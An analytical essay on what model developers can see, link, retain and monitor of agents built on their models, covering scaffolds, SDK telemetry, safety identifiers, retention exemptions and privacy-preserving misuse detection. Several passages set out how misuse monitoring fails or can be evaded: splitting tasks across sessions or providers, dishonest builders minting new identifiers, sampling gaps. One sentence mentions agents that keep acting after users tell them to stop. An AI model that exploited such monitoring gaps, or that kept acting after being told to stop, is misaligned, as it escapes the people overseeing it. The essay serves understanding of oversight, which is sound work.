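Anthropic changed the terms twice more that spring. Axios' *The AI agent buffet is closed* (2026) reports that in April its subscriptions stopped covering outside agent tools such as OpenClaw, though users could still pay for that use separately. Anthropic restored support in May with a separate monthly credit for these tools, according to Axios' *Anthropic tightens Claude limits and OpenAI courts defectors* (2026). Meanwhile, OpenAI tried to win over the dissatisfied users.

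Builders who paid for the API could still run Claude in any scaffold, so the policy was not a complete ban. But it gave heavy subscription users a strong financial reason to choose Anthropic's own scaffold, even if they thought another was better. 12 Grams of Carbon's *Anthropic Did Not Make a Mistake in Cutting Off Third-party Clients* defends the policy on business grounds. Subscription tokens cost roughly a fifth of the API price, and in return for that discount Anthropic could expand its own ecosystem and learn from data such as transcripts and which suggestions users accept.

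Builders who write their own scaffolds still depend on a model supplier. In June 2025 Anthropic gave the coding tool Windsurf less than a week's notice before cutting off most of its direct access to Claude 3.x models. Windsurf told free users to supply their own API keys and promoted Gemini as an alternative. Pan and colleagues also found that scaffolds and prompts become fitted to one model's behaviour, so an upgrade can break a working agent. Some teams keep old models running for this reason. However, more than 70% of the organisations in Datadog's data used three or more models. Some of those models may come from the same company, but many builders clearly have experience fitting their software to more than one model.

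### Whether oversight was a reason

The better visibility that OpenAI promised in 2025 was for builders. Nikunj Handa, a product manager at OpenAI, said in VentureBeat's *OpenAI unveils Responses API, open source Agents SDK* that developers could "track exactly what an agent is doing". Anthropic made a similar case for its hosted service in 2026, asking whether a builder could reconstruct every step after an agent did something surprising. Shihipar's complaint about outside scaffolds concerned what Anthropic itself could see, but he wanted that visibility to fix bugs and protect the product's reputation.

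OpenAI's launch posts for the Responses API mention monitoring in connection with one tool, computer use, where the listed safeguards included better detection of possible policy violations. Pachocki's hope that hidden reasoning would help with monitoring dates from 2024, before the Responses API existed, and he offered it as a reason for hiding the reasoning. In both cases, OpenAI did not present oversight as a reason for taking over builders' scaffolds. Builders can also turn off tracing and keep conversations on their own machines, which would be odd if the system were meant mainly for oversight rather than convenience.

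By September 2026 OpenAI had made oversight an explicit aim. Its *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* says the company added monitoring for misaligned behaviour to all tool-using work in the model's external deployment, partly to get a broad view of how its models behave. OpenAI's release notes announced this monitoring together with the rule that Astra's tool calls must go through the Responses API, but didn't give the monitoring as the reason for the rule. When OpenAI launched the Agents API a week later, it again told builders they would get better performance and have less infrastructure to maintain.

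## What a model developer can observe of an agent built on its model

According to the second premise of the oversight argument, the parts of the scaffold that moved show model developers things they could not see before. "Seeing" an agent can mean at least five things, and a model developer may have some of them without the others:

- **Content** is the text of a session: the instructions, the user's messages, the model's tool calls and their results. In the refund session it includes the complaint about the kettle and the order record.
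- **Linkage** is the ability to tell that separate API requests belong to the same session. It would let OpenAI treat the shop's five requests as one job.
- **Execution** is whether an action really happened. A refund call shows only that the model asked for a payment.
- **Identity** is who is behind a request, which can mean the shop, the customer or both.
- **Purpose** is what those people are trying to achieve.

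### Proposals for making agents visible

*Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) defines visibility as information about "where, why, how, and by whom" AI agents are used. It assesses three kinds of measure for providing this information, concentrating on what "deployers" could do. A deployer runs a model or an agent and serves it to users, and the deployers the paper considers were also the companies that had trained the models.

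An agent identifier is a label on an agent's outputs, such as a header on a request to a payment provider. Its designers would have to decide which outputs carry the label, who can read it, and whether it identifies a particular agent or only shows that an agent is involved. The label could link to an "agent card", which lists the underlying model, the agent's tools and goals, and the people responsible for it. If a regulator received reports of a scam, it could trace the transactions to a card and ask the deployer to investigate the agent or shut it down.

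Real-time monitoring means checking an agent's activity as it happens and stepping in if necessary. It works best for clear rules, such as limits on spending or on the tools an agent may use. The deployer could pause an unusually large transaction until the user approves it, much as banks suspend accounts when they suspect fraud. Monitoring doesn't require the deployer to store anything, which matters to customers who won't let a supplier keep their data.

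Activity logs, kept for later use, help with harms that appear slowly or only in aggregate, such as bias in an agent's hiring decisions over years. Chan and colleagues suggest that both the deployer and the tool provider keep logs. The deployer's log would show how the tool affected the agent's behaviour, and the tool provider's log would show more about the tool's own effects.

The paper does not recommend adopting these measures immediately. If agents do much of a person's business, logs of the agents' activity record much of what that person does, and governments or companies could abuse them.

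Later work has not settled who should hold the records. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) points out that agents can record their own activities automatically, which arguably makes their actions easier to follow than those of human agents, but still finds visibility limited. *Using the NANDA Index Architecture in Practice* (2025) proposes giving the records to the enterprise that runs the agents, which would give the model developer no new information. The enterprise's administrators could look up each agent's owner, permissions and completed tasks, and could pause or stop it. The enterprise would also use the records for billing.

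Chan and colleagues consider deployers well placed to act because they can already see the inputs and outputs of the systems they run. For the same reason, first-party agent products add less visibility than one might expect.

### The refund under six arrangements

The table below shows what the model developer can observe of the refund agent, depending on how the shop builds it. The agent doesn't otherwise need a sandbox, so for the two hosted arrangements we assume it also runs a short script to calculate the refund after a discount.

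| Arrangement | Content | Linkage | Execution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open scaffold with an open-weight model on the shop's server | None | None | None |
| Open scaffold on a stateless API | Everything the scaffold sends to the model, and the replies | Only by comparing the text of requests | The shop's report of every action |
| Stored-state API | The same | An identifier for the stored history | Direct for hosted tools, such as the policy search; otherwise the shop's report |
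| First-party SDK on the shop's server | The same, plus any traces the SDK sends to the developer | A trace identifier, if the developer receives traces | The SDK's record that a function ran and what it returned, if the developer receives traces |
| Hosted agent with the shop's sandbox | The session log | A session identifier, which also covers subagents | Direct for hosted tools; otherwise whatever the shop's machines return, including for the script |
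| Hosted agent with the developer's sandbox | The session log, and potentially the files in the sandbox | A session identifier, which also covers subagents | Direct for hosted tools and the script; the shop's report of the refund |

The table leaves out identity and purpose because they hardly change once the shop uses the developer's API. The developer knows which account pays for the requests and can learn more from their text.

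For content, what matters most is whether the shop uses the API at all. If the shop runs an open-weight model on its own server, the company that trained the model receives nothing. With even the plainest API, it receives almost everything, because the scaffold resends the history each time. Suppose Hₙ is the transcript that the scaffold sends with request n, yₙ is the model's reply and rₙ is the result of the tool call. The next request then contains

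Hₙ₊₁ = Hₙ + yₙ + rₙ

In the refund session, the fifth request therefore contains the complaint, the order record, the refund policy, all four tool calls, and the shop's confirmations of the payment and the email. A check of this request alone would cover the whole session except the closing message. This was already true of Willison's scaffold in March 2023.

The later layers mainly add linkage and execution. They let a model developer see more, but the developer's biggest source of information about an agent is older than any of these products.

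A transcript can still omit much of the data an agent handled if the model writes its tool calls as code, which OpenAI's Agents API also allows. If an agent ran such code on a shop's machines to search 10,000 orders and reported three, a stateless API would receive only those three. A model developer that ran the code in its own sandbox could in principle record the rest.

How much a model developer can observe of an agent's actions also depends on whose machines run them. If the shop supplies the sandbox, a developer hosting the scaffold has to rely on what the sandbox returns. Anthropic's engineers write that nothing in their scaffold identifies whether the sandbox is a container, a phone or a Pokémon emulator. A model developer can check more on its own machines. In the cloud version of Claude Code, all outgoing traffic passes through a proxy for audit logging and abuse prevention, according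 to Anthropic's *Data usage*. Similar records could show that an agent had contacted a payment provider, but only the provider would know whether it had paid the customer.

### Matching transcripts, and when it fails

On a stateless API, a model developer can often link requests by their text. If one request begins with an entire earlier request followed by the model's reply, the two almost certainly belong to the same session. The developer could check this without keeping the text, by comparing short fingerprints computed from each transcript.

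Several common features of agents could cause this method to fail. The cases below are inferred from how scaffolds work and don't show how often linkage fails in practice.

Subagents are one problem, because each starts with its own context. OpenAI's recorded example of a hosted session has six model responses from the main agent, two from one subagent and three from another. If a builder had run the same job on a stateless API, OpenAI would have received three transcripts, each growing separately. It could try to link them by looking for the main agent's instructions to a subagent at the start of another transcript, but that would fail if the scaffold reworded the instructions or passed them on in a file. In 2024, Chan and colleagues wrote that there were no methods for determining when an agent had created a subagent. A hosted service avoids this problem because it creates the subagents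 itself, and OpenAI's trace lists each response under the agent that produced it.

Compaction can break the overlap between a single agent's requests. When the scaffold replaces the early history with a summary, the next request no longer begins with the text of the previous one. If the model wrote the summary, the developer could match it to the model's earlier output. If the builder's code shortened the history, or another company's model wrote the summary, there might be much less to match. Even with a match, the developer could recover the removed messages only if somebody had stored them.

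Requests from different sessions can also contain much of the same text. Every session of the shop's agent starts with the same instructions and list of tools, which may run to thousands of words. Two customers who typed the same complaint would produce identical first requests, and OpenAI could not tell their sessions apart until the order records came back.

None of this matters much for the refund agent, whose sessions are short and involve no subagents. Explicit identifiers are most useful for agents that work for hours, compact their history several times and delegate parts of the job.

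### Safety identifiers and the limits of identity

A person can also split a harmful task into several sessions that each look harmless. A session identifier would not reveal this, but a stable identifier for the person might. The shop's account with OpenAI covers all of its customers, so it can't be used to tell them apart.

OpenAI asks builders to send a "safety identifier" with each request. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* describes it as a string that uniquely identifies an end user. The builder would normally create it by hashing the user's username or email address, which turns it into a fixed code. OpenAI could then recognise a returning user without receiving either. For visitors who are not logged in, the builder can send a session ID, which links the requests from that visit but reveals little about who the visitor is. According to OpenAI's *How to Incorporate a Safety Identifier*,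 the identifier replaced an earlier field called "user".

OpenAI's *Safety checks* explains how the company uses these identifiers. From GPT-5 onwards, OpenAI classifies requests by risk. If an organisation repeatedly reaches the high thresholds, OpenAI returns an error and sends a warning email. If the requests continue past a deadline, usually seven days, the organisation loses access to the model. When a request carries a safety identifier, OpenAI can act against one end user instead. It may delay that user's replies while it runs further checks, or block the identifier from its models. OpenAI cannot currently unblock an individual identifier, so a mistaken block could be hard to correct.

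OpenAI currently uses these restrictions for suspicious activity in biology and chemistry, so a customer who used the shop's agent to get false refunds would probably not trigger them.

Safety identifiers are also optional, and OpenAI has to rely on builders to use them properly. A blocked customer could open a new account with the builder and receive a new identifier, so OpenAI asks builders to prevent this. Honest builders have reason to cooperate, since one customer's misuse could otherwise lead to everyone losing access, but a dishonest builder could invent a new identifier for every request. The system is therefore better at catching people who misuse someone else's agent than people who build an agent for a harmful purpose.

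Intermediaries can make it harder for a model developer to tell end users apart. OpenRouter's *User Tracking* explains that the routing service passes on a hashed identity for each end user if the builder supplies one. Otherwise, the model developer sees all of the builder's customers as one user, and a block caused by one of them can affect the whole account.

First-party agent building added little to what a model developer can observe through safety identifiers. These identifiers work in the older Chat Completions API as well as in the Responses API, so a company with its own scaffold can send them just as easily.

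Purpose is even harder to observe, because a model developer has to infer it. The instructions for the refund agent describe an ordinary shop, but a fraudster could write the same instructions. A request to list customers with expensive recent orders could begin a courtesy email or a phishing campaign. The goals listed on one of Chan and colleagues' agent cards would help only if the person who supplied them was honest. Linkage and identity can narrow the possibilities. For example, refund claims for thirty broken kettles from one customer are more informative than anything in a single session.

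### What the SDKs send, and to whom

With an SDK, the agent runs on the builder's machines, so the developer's view depends partly on telemetry, the data that a program automatically sends about its own operation. OpenAI and Anthropic chose quite different defaults. The following table assumes that the builder buys the model directly from its developer:

| Data | Recipient | Default |
|---|---|---|
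| OpenAI's Agents SDK: traces, including inputs and outputs | OpenAI | On |
| Claude Code: speed, reliability and usage patterns, without code or file paths | Anthropic | On |
| Claude Code: error reports | Sentry, an error-logging service | On |
| Claude Code: the name of a website before the agent fetches a page from it | Anthropic | On |
| Claude Code: the full conversation, when a user submits feedback | Anthropic | Only when the user submits it |
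| Claude Code and Claude Agent SDK: detailed traces, metrics and events | A collector that the builder chooses | Off |

These rows cover data beyond the model requests themselves, which reach the company that serves the model in any case.

The Agents SDK normally uses the same OpenAI key for model requests and traces, according to OpenAI's *Configuring the SDK*, so a builder who uses an OpenAI model sends traces without any extra setup. OpenAI already has most of the text in these traces, but they add an identifier that joins the steps, the time each step took, and a record that the builder's function ran. Builders can also give traces from the same conversation a shared group identifier. Another setting removes inputs and outputs, so OpenAI receives the sequence of steps without their text.

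Anthropic's SDK runs the Claude Code program in the background. Its detailed telemetry is for the builder, who has to turn it on and choose where to send it. The telemetry normally leaves out what the agent reads and writes. It records the identity tied to the credential the builder uses to call Anthropic, so the builder has to add an identifier to tell one customer's session from another's.

The builder's tracing can still let Anthropic link an agent's requests as a side effect. Anthropic's *Monitoring usage* explains that when tracing is on and Claude Code connects directly to Anthropic's API, each model request carries a "traceparent" header, a standard label that identifies the trace the request belongs to. Subagents' steps belong to the same trace as the agent that started them, so Anthropic could connect their requests without comparing any text. Anthropic presents the header as a way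 to join the builder's trace to the one on Anthropic's servers and doesn't mention monitoring for misuse. Other companies that supply the model don't receive the header.

The operational metrics that Anthropic collects for itself are much less detailed. According to the August 2025 version of Anthropic's *Data usage*, Claude Code sent them to an outside service, Statsig, but they now go to Anthropic. Builders can turn them off, and they are normally off when the builder buys Claude through Amazon Bedrock, Google's Vertex AI or Microsoft Foundry. Before Claude Code fetches a web page, it also sends the site's name, but not the full address, to Anthropic for comparison with a blocklist. This check is on by default whichever company supplies the model, but builders can turn it off.

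Buying through a cloud company can also change who receives the prompts. Of those three services, Anthropic describes only Microsoft Foundry as routing requests to Anthropic's own infrastructure. The API entries in the earlier table are for APIs that the model developer runs. If a shop uses Bedrock, some of those entries may describe what Amazon, rather than the model developer, can see.

In its January 2026 dispute with outside coding tools, Anthropic could not properly diagnose the problems Shihipar complained of, even though its servers received the tools' prompts. It probably lacked operational data about the software sending them. The dispute also showed that traffic patterns can be unreliable evidence of misuse. When Anthropic tightened its safeguards, its abuse filters automatically banned some users by mistake, according to VentureBeat, and the company had to reverse the bans.

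### Agents that involve two companies

If the shop uses OpenAI's SDK to run an agent on a Claude model, Anthropic receives the model requests, while OpenAI may receive the traces. OpenAI offers this tracing free for other companies' models. OpenAI could therefore have a better-linked record of the agent's session than Anthropic, even though Anthropic trained the model and covers it in its safety framework. Anthropic might have to reconstruct the session by matching overlapping text across requests.

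In many such cases OpenAI probably receives nothing. Builders in the forum thread *Agents SDK* found that the library skips the upload if it cannot find an OpenAI key. The documentation for LiteLLM, a gateway to many companies' models, includes an example that runs Claude in OpenAI's SDK with tracing switched off.

*Models*, a page in OpenAI's guide to the SDK, also covers agents that use models from two companies. The shop might use one of Google's models for triage and one of OpenAI's for refunds. If the triage agent hands over the whole conversation, OpenAI receives the complaint and everything that follows, while Google sees nothing after the handoff. If a manager agent on Google's model stays in charge and consults the refund agent as a tool, OpenAI might receive only the question of whether a broken kettle qualifies for a refund. Neither company would have an identifier that the other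 recognised.

Chan and colleagues had warned that users could combine systems from different deployers, each of which might seem too minor on its own to justify visibility measures. Someone could also do this deliberately to avoid detection. For example, a fraudster could have one company's model extract names and recent orders from a stolen file and another's write emails about a failed delivery, and each task would look much like routine office work.

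For agents that no single deployer can see, Chan and colleagues turn to tool providers. A payment provider sees the refund whichever models the shop used, and it could refuse requests from agents that lack an identifier. But an agent could avoid the check by using the provider's website as a person would. If providers accepted only agents from a few approved deployers, those deployers would gain much power over everyone else. Chan and colleagues suggest free, open tools for issuing identifiers, modelled on Let's Encrypt, the non-profit that gives websites free security certificates.

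They also consider asking companies that rent out computing power to look for agents running on open models. This would work mainly for very large deployments, which use enough computing power to stand out. A shop running one refund agent on its own server would not appear in those companies' records.

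## How long model developers keep agent data, and which customers are exempt

The third premise of the oversight argument is that model developers keep the data that reaches them and examine it. A developer can check a request as it arrives, but later it can examine only what it has stored. If OpenAI discovered in November that fraudsters had used shops' refund agents for a new scam in September, it could start blocking similar requests at once. But it would need records to find the September cases, and it would probably have deleted many of those records under its default rules.

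### Logs, stored state and traces

OpenAI may hold data from the same refund in three places, each for a different purpose:

| Record | Purpose | Who uses it | How long OpenAI keeps it by default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abuse-monitoring logs | Enforcing OpenAI's policies | OpenAI's automated systems and reviewers | Up to 30 days |
| Application state | Making a feature work, such as a stored conversation | The builder, and the software that runs the feature | At least 30 days for a response; until deletion for a conversation or a hosted agent's session |
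| Traces | Debugging | The builder, in a dashboard | OpenAI's table of retention periods gives none |

OpenAI creates abuse-monitoring logs for almost all use of its API. These logs may contain prompts, replies and the results of OpenAI's automated classifiers. OpenAI can keep them for longer than 30 days if the law requires it or if doing so is reasonably necessary to prevent harm. Outside contractors help with some reviews. According to OpenAI's *Sub-processor list*, these contractors receive only flagged content and keep samples only while the review lasts.

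The "store" setting in the Responses API controls application state. If the shop sets it to false, OpenAI doesn't save the response for later requests, but the same text still goes into the abuse-monitoring logs.

Hosted agents leave a longer record. If the shop runs its refunds on OpenAI's Agents API and never deletes a session, the session outlasts the abuse-monitoring log of the same refund, which normally expires after 30 days. OpenAI keeps that log for enforcement. But it describes application state, such as this session, as data it needs to carry out the builder's request, and doesn't list detecting misuse among its purposes.

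### OpenAI's two exemptions

Customers can ask OpenAI to leave their content out of the abuse-monitoring logs. If OpenAI approves, they become responsible for making sure their users follow its policies.

Under Modified Abuse Monitoring, the logs no longer contain the customer's prompts and replies, but every API feature still works. The shop could let OpenAI store its conversations for the agent's use while keeping them out of the logs.

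Zero data retention also removes the content from the logs, and OpenAI treats "store" as false on every request, even if the builder's code sets it to true. The refund agent then has to send its own history each time, and it cannot use OpenAI's tracing.

A customer with zero data retention can still leave data with OpenAI. Conversations, file search indexes and the Agents API don't qualify for it and may still store data. Background mode saves a response for roughly ten minutes so that the builder's program can collect it. A hosted code sandbox holds files until it expires or the builder deletes it. The company that runs a remote MCP server decides how long to keep the data it receives from an agent. OpenAI also keeps images that its classifiers flag as possible child sexual abuse material, because US law requires it to report them.

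### Anthropic's rules, and a note on Google

By default, Anthropic keeps API prompts and replies for 30 days. Its *API and data retention* describes an older form of zero data retention, now called Legacy ZDR, under which Anthropic stores neither after returning the reply. Anthropic still keeps its safety classifiers' results for Legacy ZDR customers. If the classifiers flag a session, it may also keep the text for up to two years.

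Whether a tool qualifies for Legacy ZDR depends largely on where it runs. Anthropic's tools for running commands and editing files qualify because they run on the builder's machines. Its hosted code sandbox, file storage and connector for remote MCP servers do not qualify. Anthropic normally lets exempt customers use these features, but the arrangement does not cover the data involved.

The Claude Agent SDK sends ordinary model requests from the builder's machine, so the rules for the builder's API account apply to it. Anthropic's *Zero data retention* warns that the exemption doesn't cover sessions where a developer signs in to Claude Code with a personal account or uses another organisation's key.

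Claude Managed Agents stores the conversation, the state of the sandbox and the agent's outputs, according to Anthropic's *Claude Managed Agents overview*. Anthropic keeps the transcripts until the builder deletes them. It now makes an exception for a self-hosted version in which the builder stores the transcripts. This version qualifies for Legacy ZDR (zero data retention).

For a shop with zero data retention, the choice of scaffold therefore affects what the model developer keeps. The table leaves out flagged content and legal exceptions:

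| How the shop runs its agent | Text or files left with OpenAI | Text or files left with Anthropic, under Legacy ZDR |
|---|---|---|
| Its own loop, or the developer's SDK, with the shop's own tools | None | None |
| The same, with the developer's code sandbox | Files, until the sandbox expires | Sandbox data, for up to 30 days |
| The developer's standard hosted agent | The session, until the shop deletes it | The session, until the shop deletes it |

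Anthropic no longer offers Legacy ZDR for its most capable models unless it expressly agrees to do so. Since 9 June 2026, it has required 30 days' retention for Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5 and later models of similar capability, according to its *Data retention practices for Covered Models*. By default, no employee can read the retained conversations, but a small group of approved reviewers can in certain cases, such as when a classifier flags something. A log that the reviewers cannot alter records each access.

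A customer can turn retention on for one workspace and keep zero retention in the others. But the change applies only to new requests (Anthropic, *Turn on data retention for a workspace*), so Anthropic cannot use it to recover earlier sessions after an incident.

Google, whose Interactions API stores the history unless the builder turns this off, also makes zero-retention agreements. A reply from the coding tool Cursor in the forum thread *Retention of cloud agent sessions* lists zero-retention agreements with Google's Vertex AI, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Cursor itself stores the transcripts of its cloud agents, along with snapshots of the machines they run on, because the agents could not work without them. In cases like this, the builder has a full record that the model developers lack.

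### When a cloud company sells the model

Builders can also buy Claude from Amazon, Google or Microsoft. Anthropic is the data processor, the company that handles the data on the customer's behalf, for some of these services: Microsoft Foundry, Claude Platform on AWS, and the version of Claude on Google Cloud that Anthropic manages.

On Amazon Bedrock and the version that Google manages, the cloud company is the data processor and sets the retention rules. Anthropic might hold 30 days of refund sessions from one shop and none from another, even if both buy the same Claude model through Amazon.

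Anthropic's 30-day retention rule for its most capable models applies however customers access them, but on Bedrock and Google's own platform the retained data stays with the cloud company. AWS's *Data retention* lists Claude Fable 5 as available only to customers who choose a setting called "provider_data_share". The name suggests that Amazon shares data with Anthropic, while Anthropic describes the data as staying in AWS. Both could be accurate, since Anthropic could examine the data while AWS stores it.

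### The case for keeping nothing

An agent's transcript can reveal more than a chat because it includes whatever the tools return. The order record for the kettle may include the customer's name and address, and the customer may not know that OpenAI receives it. An agent at a hospital or a law firm could read the files of people who never chose to deal with an AI system. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy* (2025) that AI accounts may be among the most personally sensitive that people ever have.

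Limiting which employees can see stored data doesn't protect it from theft or court orders. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies* describes how the court in The New York Times's copyright case against OpenAI ordered the company to keep chats that were due for deletion, including those users had already erased. OpenAI said the order didn't affect customers with zero data retention, because it had never stored their data. A Cloud Security Alliance post introducing a standard for confidential cloud computing concludes that prompts are certain to be safe from subpoenas, theft and leaks only if nobody stores them.

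Many businesses also have legal duties that a supplier's good intentions cannot satisfy. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* reports that, of the more than 100 businesses the company heard from, some must follow strict rules about who may see privileged legal documents or drug-safety reports. If they let another company store their data, they may have to notify all their own customers and change their contracts.

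The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs AI benchmarks, declined to carry out its verified tests of Claude Fable 5 because it would have had to expose its private test questions.

Customers also have to trust the model developer not to change the terms. Anthropic's June rule overrode companies' existing zero-retention agreements, as Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* points out. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had disclosed its specific criteria for judging activity unsafe, so customers could not predict which conversations would be flagged.

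These are strong reasons for short retention, especially for banks, hospitals and law firms, which seem unlikely to misuse a model deliberately. But other people can misuse their accounts. Anthropic reports that some of the misuse it has seen involved credentials stolen from enterprise customers, which it finds difficult to detect without monitoring traffic for unusual behaviour. A bank whose key was stolen might also want retained records to see how the key was used.

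### Private Safety Processing

Some misuse also involves requests that each look harmless. Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gave an example in Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). Someone asks in one conversation about weaknesses in a company's software, and in a later one about remote access or what security tools can detect. Together, they may show that a cyberattack is under way.

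OpenAI acknowledged in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (19 August 2026) that its safety systems for zero-retention customers judged each interaction individually. It named risks that may become visible only across interactions: people who repeatedly probe the safeguards, coordinate several accounts or disguise a threat as routine research, and agents that keep acting after their users have told them to stop.

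The limitation matters more when someone splits a task across sessions or accounts than within a single agent session, where each request normally includes the session's earlier history.

OpenAI's proposed solution is Private Safety Processing, which it began rolling out to API customers on 22 September. Convective's *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*, written by an AI consultancy, describes the storage arrangements from OpenAI's implementation guide. Together with OpenAI's own announcement, it gives this sequence for a customer with zero data retention:

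1. OpenAI's classifiers check a request and its reply.
2. If a classifier refers the exchange for more checks, or a sampling rule selects it, the system encrypts the prompt and reply.
3. The system writes the encrypted record to the customer's own storage at Amazon or Microsoft. The record expires after 30 days, and the customer must not set the storage to delete it sooner. OpenAI keeps an index and a reference to the location, but no copy.
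4. Automated systems examine related records together and look for patterns of misuse.
5. If they find one, OpenAI receives an alert with a category and a severity, but none of the text. The customer receives the full alert.

OpenAI's staff can use the alert to decide whether to restrict the customer. The customer can investigate using its own records, and can share them with OpenAI if it wants to appeal.

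Private Safety Processing therefore does retain data, but the customer holds it. Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst at Greyhound Research, explains in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026) that a system cannot detect behaviour over time without retaining some information. In Gogia's view, OpenAI wants the customer to hold the case and the supplier to hold the alert, while Anthropic wanted enough content to investigate the case itself.

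The selection in step 2 could be a weakness. Suppose an attacker sends two harmless-looking requests in separate sessions, no classifier refers either of them, and the sampling rule independently keeps one request in ten. The chance that the system keeps both is 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%. It would be much more likely to keep both if the classifier readily referred doubtful cases, or if the sampling rule kept all the requests from one user.

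OpenAI promises that its personnel cannot see the content, but *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies* observes that OpenAI's software has to read the text at some point to find a pattern. When that article appeared, neither company had published an independent audit of its design.

Sai Deep Tetali, who leads work on private infrastructure at OpenAI, argues in *Improving Safety with Privacy* that technology can provide stronger guarantees than a policy. One example is remote attestation, which lets an outsider check what software a server is running. Tetali also lists remaining problems, including appeals, incidents and software updates.

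In August, Anthropic wrote in a risk report that its 30-day rule would probably be unpopular and could hurt its business if competitors didn't follow. Soon after OpenAI's preview, it announced a similar approach, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which lets customers keep the monitoring data in their own cloud storage while Anthropic's automated systems examine it. Anthropic sends any alerts to the customer, and no Anthropic employee has to review them. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* notes that the customer therefore needs its own staff to deal with the alerts.

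That works if the customer is the victim of a stolen key or a dishonest employee. It would work badly if the customer were misusing the model, so it matters which customers are eligible. While it prepared the system, Anthropic temporarily offered selected customers zero retention on Fable models for "their own internal business applications", according to its *Covered Models*, so a refund agent that talks to the public might not have qualified.

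Under the new safeguards, customers who keep their monitoring data in their own storage cannot run sessions on Managed Agents, Anthropic's hosted agent service. They can still build agents, but they have to run the agent loop themselves. Some of the customers with the most sensitive data therefore cannot use the product that would give Anthropic the fullest record.

### OpenAI's right to withdraw the exemption

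OpenAI called zero data retention "a clear promise" in its August announcement, but its current rules let it exclude particular models from zero data retention for specific customers if it notifies them in writing beforehand. It can do the same with Modified Abuse Monitoring.

The customer would then use the model under one of two other arrangements. With Private Retention, OpenAI keeps the content in encrypted logs on infrastructure it manages, and no person reviews the content unless the law requires a review. With Safety Retention, OpenAI may keep content that its classifiers flag, and its reviewers may read it. OpenAI reserves Safety Retention for cases where it is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks.

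Neither arrangement covers the Agents API. A customer that moved to one of them because of a suspected severe risk would have to run its agent through another interface, such as the Responses API, to stay within the arrangement's terms.

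## What usage monitoring has found in API traffic and in first-party agents

Anthropic and OpenAI both publish findings from the data they keep. Some are statistics on how people use agents, and others describe misuse the companies have stopped. These findings allow a rough comparison between what a model developer learns from ordinary API traffic and what it learns from its own agent.

### How Clio groups conversations

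Anthropic's staff could not read millions of conversations a day, and many customers would object if they tried. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe the system that Anthropic built to find patterns without staff reading the conversations:

1. A model answers a set question about each conversation, such as what task the user wanted done, and leaves out private details.
2. Clio converts the answers into embeddings and sorts them with k-means, a standard method that puts each item in the group whose centre is nearest.
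3. It discards any group that comes from too few accounts or conversations.
4. A model reads samples from each remaining group and writes a title and a summary, again without private details.
5. Another check removes summaries that still contain private information. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a paper about extracting such information from Clio's output, explains that a model grades each summary from 1 to 5 for privacy.
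6. Clio arranges the groups in a hierarchy that staff can browse.

If many shops ran refund agents on Claude, staff might see a group called "handle refund requests" and its size, but nothing about the broken kettle.

Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio on 19,476 invented chats whose topics they already knew. Clio put 94% of them in the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing. A run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49, or a twentieth of a cent each.

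When Anthropic uses Clio to look for misuse, it turns off the minimum group size and the final privacy check, and a small number of authorised staff can trace the results back to individual accounts. It also runs these searches on some of its API traffic, but excludes certain accounts, including those of trusted organisations with zero data retention.

In one case, Clio found a large group of conversations in which many accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but when staff investigated the accounts, they found a coordinated spam operation and banned it. Clio compared what the conversations were about, so it didn't need an identifier to link them.

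In October 2024 Anthropic released a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that could operate a computer, an early kind of agent. It also ran Clio on a large sample of conversations in which Claude was operating a computer. Staff used the results to adjust safeguards and act against some accounts.

Clio finds patterns across many conversations, so it is not useful for spotting a single case of extreme misuse. If one customer tricked one shop's agent into paying a large refund, Clio would probably miss it. Clio also cannot prove that a kind of misuse is absent, and it analyses only the conversations, not their effects in the world.

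### Almost a million tool calls, without their sessions

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) uses the same kind of privacy-preserving analysis to study agents. It draws on a random sample of 998,481 public API tool calls from thousands of customers, and on Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding agent.

The researchers had to study the API calls one at a time because Anthropic had "no reliable way" to tell which requests belonged to the same session. Each call included the instructions and the conversation up to that point. If the sample included the shop's refund call, Claude could use the complaint, the order record and the refund policy to classify it. But the researchers could not see whether the agent then emailed the customer.

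Matching overlapping transcripts would probably link many simple sessions like this one, but would be less reliable for more complex agents. Anthropic wants any linking method to protect privacy and calls for companies to develop one together.

Claude classified the calls, with these results:

- 80% came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for human approval.
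- 73% appeared to have a human involved in some way.
- 0.8% appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. That is still about 8,000 calls in the sample.
- Almost half were for software engineering. Customer service, sales, finance and online retail each made up no more than a few per cent.

Human involvement was less common in more complex tasks. It appeared in 87% of calls for the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, and 67% of calls for the most complex, such as writing a compiler. Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes impractical when a task has many steps, and that complex tasks may come from experienced users who give agents more freedom.

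Claude also scored each call from 1 to 10 for risk and for autonomy, meaning how independently the agent seemed to be working. Most calls were low-risk. One group of calls, which involved retrieving patients' medical records, averaged 4.4 for risk. Another, which involved trading cryptocurrency for profit, averaged 2.2 for risk but 7.7 for autonomy. Anthropic uses these scores to compare actions and does not treat them as precise measurements.

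The biggest weakness is that Anthropic could not tell real actions from simulated ones. It could not confirm whether the trades Claude ordered took place, and it believes that many of the apparent data thefts were security tests. The group with the highest risk score in its published examples, at 6.0, involved hiding code that steals access keys. If most of those calls were tests, the sample exaggerates how much dangerous work agents do, though a real attacker could also make an attack look like a test.

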